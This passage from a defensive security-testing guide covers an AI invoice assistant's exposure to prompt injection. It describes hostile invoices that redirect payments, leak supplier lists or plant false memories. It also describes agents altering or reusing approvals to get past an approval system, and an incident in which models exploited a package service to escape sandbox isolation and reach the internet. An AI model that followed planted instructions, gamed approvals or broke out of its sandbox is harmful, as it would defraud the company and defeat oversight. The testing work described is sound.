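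A detector that looks for planted instructions can lower the task completion rate much more. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo's user tasks under attack with no defence and only 32% with a detector. On the banking tasks, the figure fell from 78% to 34%. A flaw in the benchmark lowers scores both with and without a detector, so it doesn't explain the fall. In one test, the planted text replaced the details of the bill the user wanted to pay, so GPT-4o could not have completed the task with any defence.

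AgentDojo lists images as a future extension, so these results are about text. Isolation should also work for a photographed invoice, because it depends on which model receives the invoice, not on the file's format, but a company would have to test that.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* offers a useful standard for such a test: it compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. A tester can approximate this by comparing the tool calls from each invoice with and without a planted instruction, and should run both versions repeatedly. An extra call or a different destination is a finding, even if the assistant's reply to the clerk looks normal.

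### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve consequential actions limits the harm a misled assistant can do. The software that carries out the action, rather than the model, has to enforce this requirement. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three commercial models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. One model treated a bare request to go ahead as approval and permitted all of them.

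Jing then built a system in which a policy program outside the model approves or rejects each proposed action. Tests exposed two weaknesses in the approvals. At first, an agent could get one action approved and then change what would run. Later, an agent could reuse an old approval, and the system blocked only 78% of attacks of that kind. Jing fixed both weaknesses by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid only once. The system then blocked all of those attacks.

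In the invoice assistant, an approval should therefore cover one payee, account number and amount. The tester can approve a practice payment, change one digit of the account number and try to release the payment, then try to use the original approval twice. The altered payment and the second use of the approval should both fail.

The person approving also needs information that the attacker doesn't control. If the clerk compares the draft with the invoice, the fraudulent account number will match. She should see the account number from the supplier's record beside the new one, and confirm any change by calling a phone number the company already had.

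Approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of routine payments may stop reading them. Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a month and 1% have an account number that isn't on record. Requiring extra confirmation only for those would reduce the number of checks from 10,000 to 100, so clerks could do each one more carefully. To measure whether clerks notice doctored drafts, the company can include some in an exercise that staff have agreed to, since the provider's rules may forbid deceiving them.

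### Outbound connections and sandboxes

Restricting outbound connections stops a misled assistant from sending data to an attacker's server. AWS describes how a company can connect its machines to Bedrock through a private link, with no route to the public internet. The assistant then can't look up a supplier's website unless the company opens a specific route, and someone has to maintain the list of exceptions. Data can still leave through a permitted channel. For example, an assistant that can email any supplier could leak the supplier list by email, even without internet access.

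A tester can set up a harmless web server and try to contact it from the assistant's environment, then send made-up data through each permitted channel to see whether anything checks the recipient. The second test is easy to forget because it uses only legitimate connections.

A short-lived sandbox limits how long an attack can last. The service deletes the sandbox after each task, along with any hostile file or altered setting in it. Starting a new one takes time, and the user loses any work not saved elsewhere. The tester can check that deletion works by leaving a harmless marker file, ending the session and looking for the file in the next one. The assistant's long-term memory needs a separate check, because it may be stored outside the sandbox.

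Jing's results suggest that a sandbox can matter as much as the rules around it. Across the whole test set, the complete system reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%. The same system without the sandbox let 30.8% through. The complete system blocked 11.1% of ordinary tasks, apparently 6 of 54, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Jing partly simulated the sandbox. Running 66 attacks on the real one gave a similar total, but the results for individual attacks often differed. Jing wrote both the system and its test, so an independent attacker might do better.

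Sandbox isolation has failed in practice. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes how its models reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a permitted service that supplied software packages.

### Logs and alerts

Logs and alerts can help the company stop the next harmful action and find what needs repair, though they don't prevent the first one. For each invoice, the company needs a record of the file, the model version, each tool call, the filter's decisions and the person who approved the payment. These records take up storage, and because they contain sensitive data, they need their own access limits.

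Logs can also be incomplete. In Jing's system, two processes writing to the log at the same time lost about 10% of the records, and eight processes lost 31%. Neither case produced an error message. A tester can check for missing records by generating a known number of events during a busy period and counting the log entries.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring tool reported suspicious network scanning on June 27, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. For the invoice assistant, the tester should trigger an alert at an agreed time and measure how long the security staff take to suspend the assistant's credentials.

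### A hostile invoice with and without payment authority

The table shows what happens after the filter misses four versions of a hostile invoice and the model obeys any planted instruction. In the middle column, the assistant can change supplier records, release payments, send email and keep memories between sessions. In the last column, it can only draft payments, and the company has the other controls in place.

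| What the invoice contains | Assistant with payment authority | Assistant that can only draft |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to pay a new account | The money leaves before anyone looks | A draft waits, marked as differing from the supplier's record |
| An altered account number and no instruction | The money leaves, and no injection detector had anything to find | The same draft waits, with the same mark |
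| An instruction to email the supplier list | The list reaches the attacker | The assistant has no email tool, and the network blocks other routes |
| An instruction to remember a false account for later | Later payments may go there too | The memory disappears with the session |

Removing the model's payment authority doesn't protect the company if a clerk approves the draft without checking it. But the attacker now has to deceive both the model and the clerk, who can phone the supplier. The company loses some of the benefit of automation, but could recover part of it by automatically releasing small payments to accounts that have been on record for months. An attacker would then gain little by changing an invoice, though a dishonest supplier could still inflate the amount.

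Separate controls can still share a weakness. If the assistant can edit the supplier's record that the invoice is checked against, one injection could change the record and the next could pass the check. The tester should therefore try changing the record and then submitting the invoice.

### From a finding to a repair

A severity rating determines which finding the company repairs first. The rating depends more on the consequences in the table than on how strange the model's reply looks. An injection that redirects a payment is critical if the payment goes out automatically. The same injection might rate as moderate in an assistant that can only write drafts, provided the tester has confirmed that the approval rule works. If the company later lets the assistant make payments again, it has to raise the rating, even though the model hasn't changed.

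The severity rating of a flaw can greatly change how much a researcher earns from Microsoft's Copilot bounty. A complete report of a flaw that lets an attacker inject code earns $30,000 if Microsoft rates it critical, $5,000 if moderate and nothing if low. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much. For "inference manipulation", a category specific to AI, the top award is $8,000. Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but doesn't specify how often an intermittent one has to work.

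How to retest depends on the repair. If the company changed a permission, the tester can repeat the forbidden request a few times and expect it to fail every time. If the company changed the model or filter, the tester needs hundreds of runs. The tester also has to look for other ways to get the same result. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the flaws its models had used in the package service, and resumed its tests on July 7. The next day, the models began exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

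A regression test is a saved test that the company reruns after each change to check whether an old problem has returned. OpenAI recommends continuous automated testing, since several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. For the invoice assistant, the saved set should include the doctored invoices that once succeeded, requests the accounting system must refuse, and ordinary invoices that must still go through. The company can add these to the fixed inputs it reruns to detect unannounced changes by the provider.

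Disclosure means telling whoever can repair the flaw, usually before publishing the details. A company can fix its own approval rule but has to report a faulty filter or sandbox to the provider. OpenAI reported the first flaw in its package service to the developer, JFrog, on July 6, and later worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and check the patches that fixed them. To limit the damage from flaws nobody had found yet, OpenAI also removed the service from the environment where the models ran, cut outbound access and required a stronger type of sandbox.

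Providers don't accept every finding as a vulnerability. Microsoft usually declines to pay for injections that affect only the attacker, cases where a model merely pretends to run code, and types of weakness for which it is already investigating a broad fix. In September 2025, it removed "model manipulation" from the categories eligible for awards. Researchers can still report harmful content through the same portal under the label "AI derived harm", and these reports may lead to changes even if they earn no award.

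OpenAI's exclusion for code that runs inside its sandbox would probably cover a report that an assistant had separated the EICAR string from a picture. The exclusion would not apply if the string had reached another customer's files, because the sandbox exists to prevent that.
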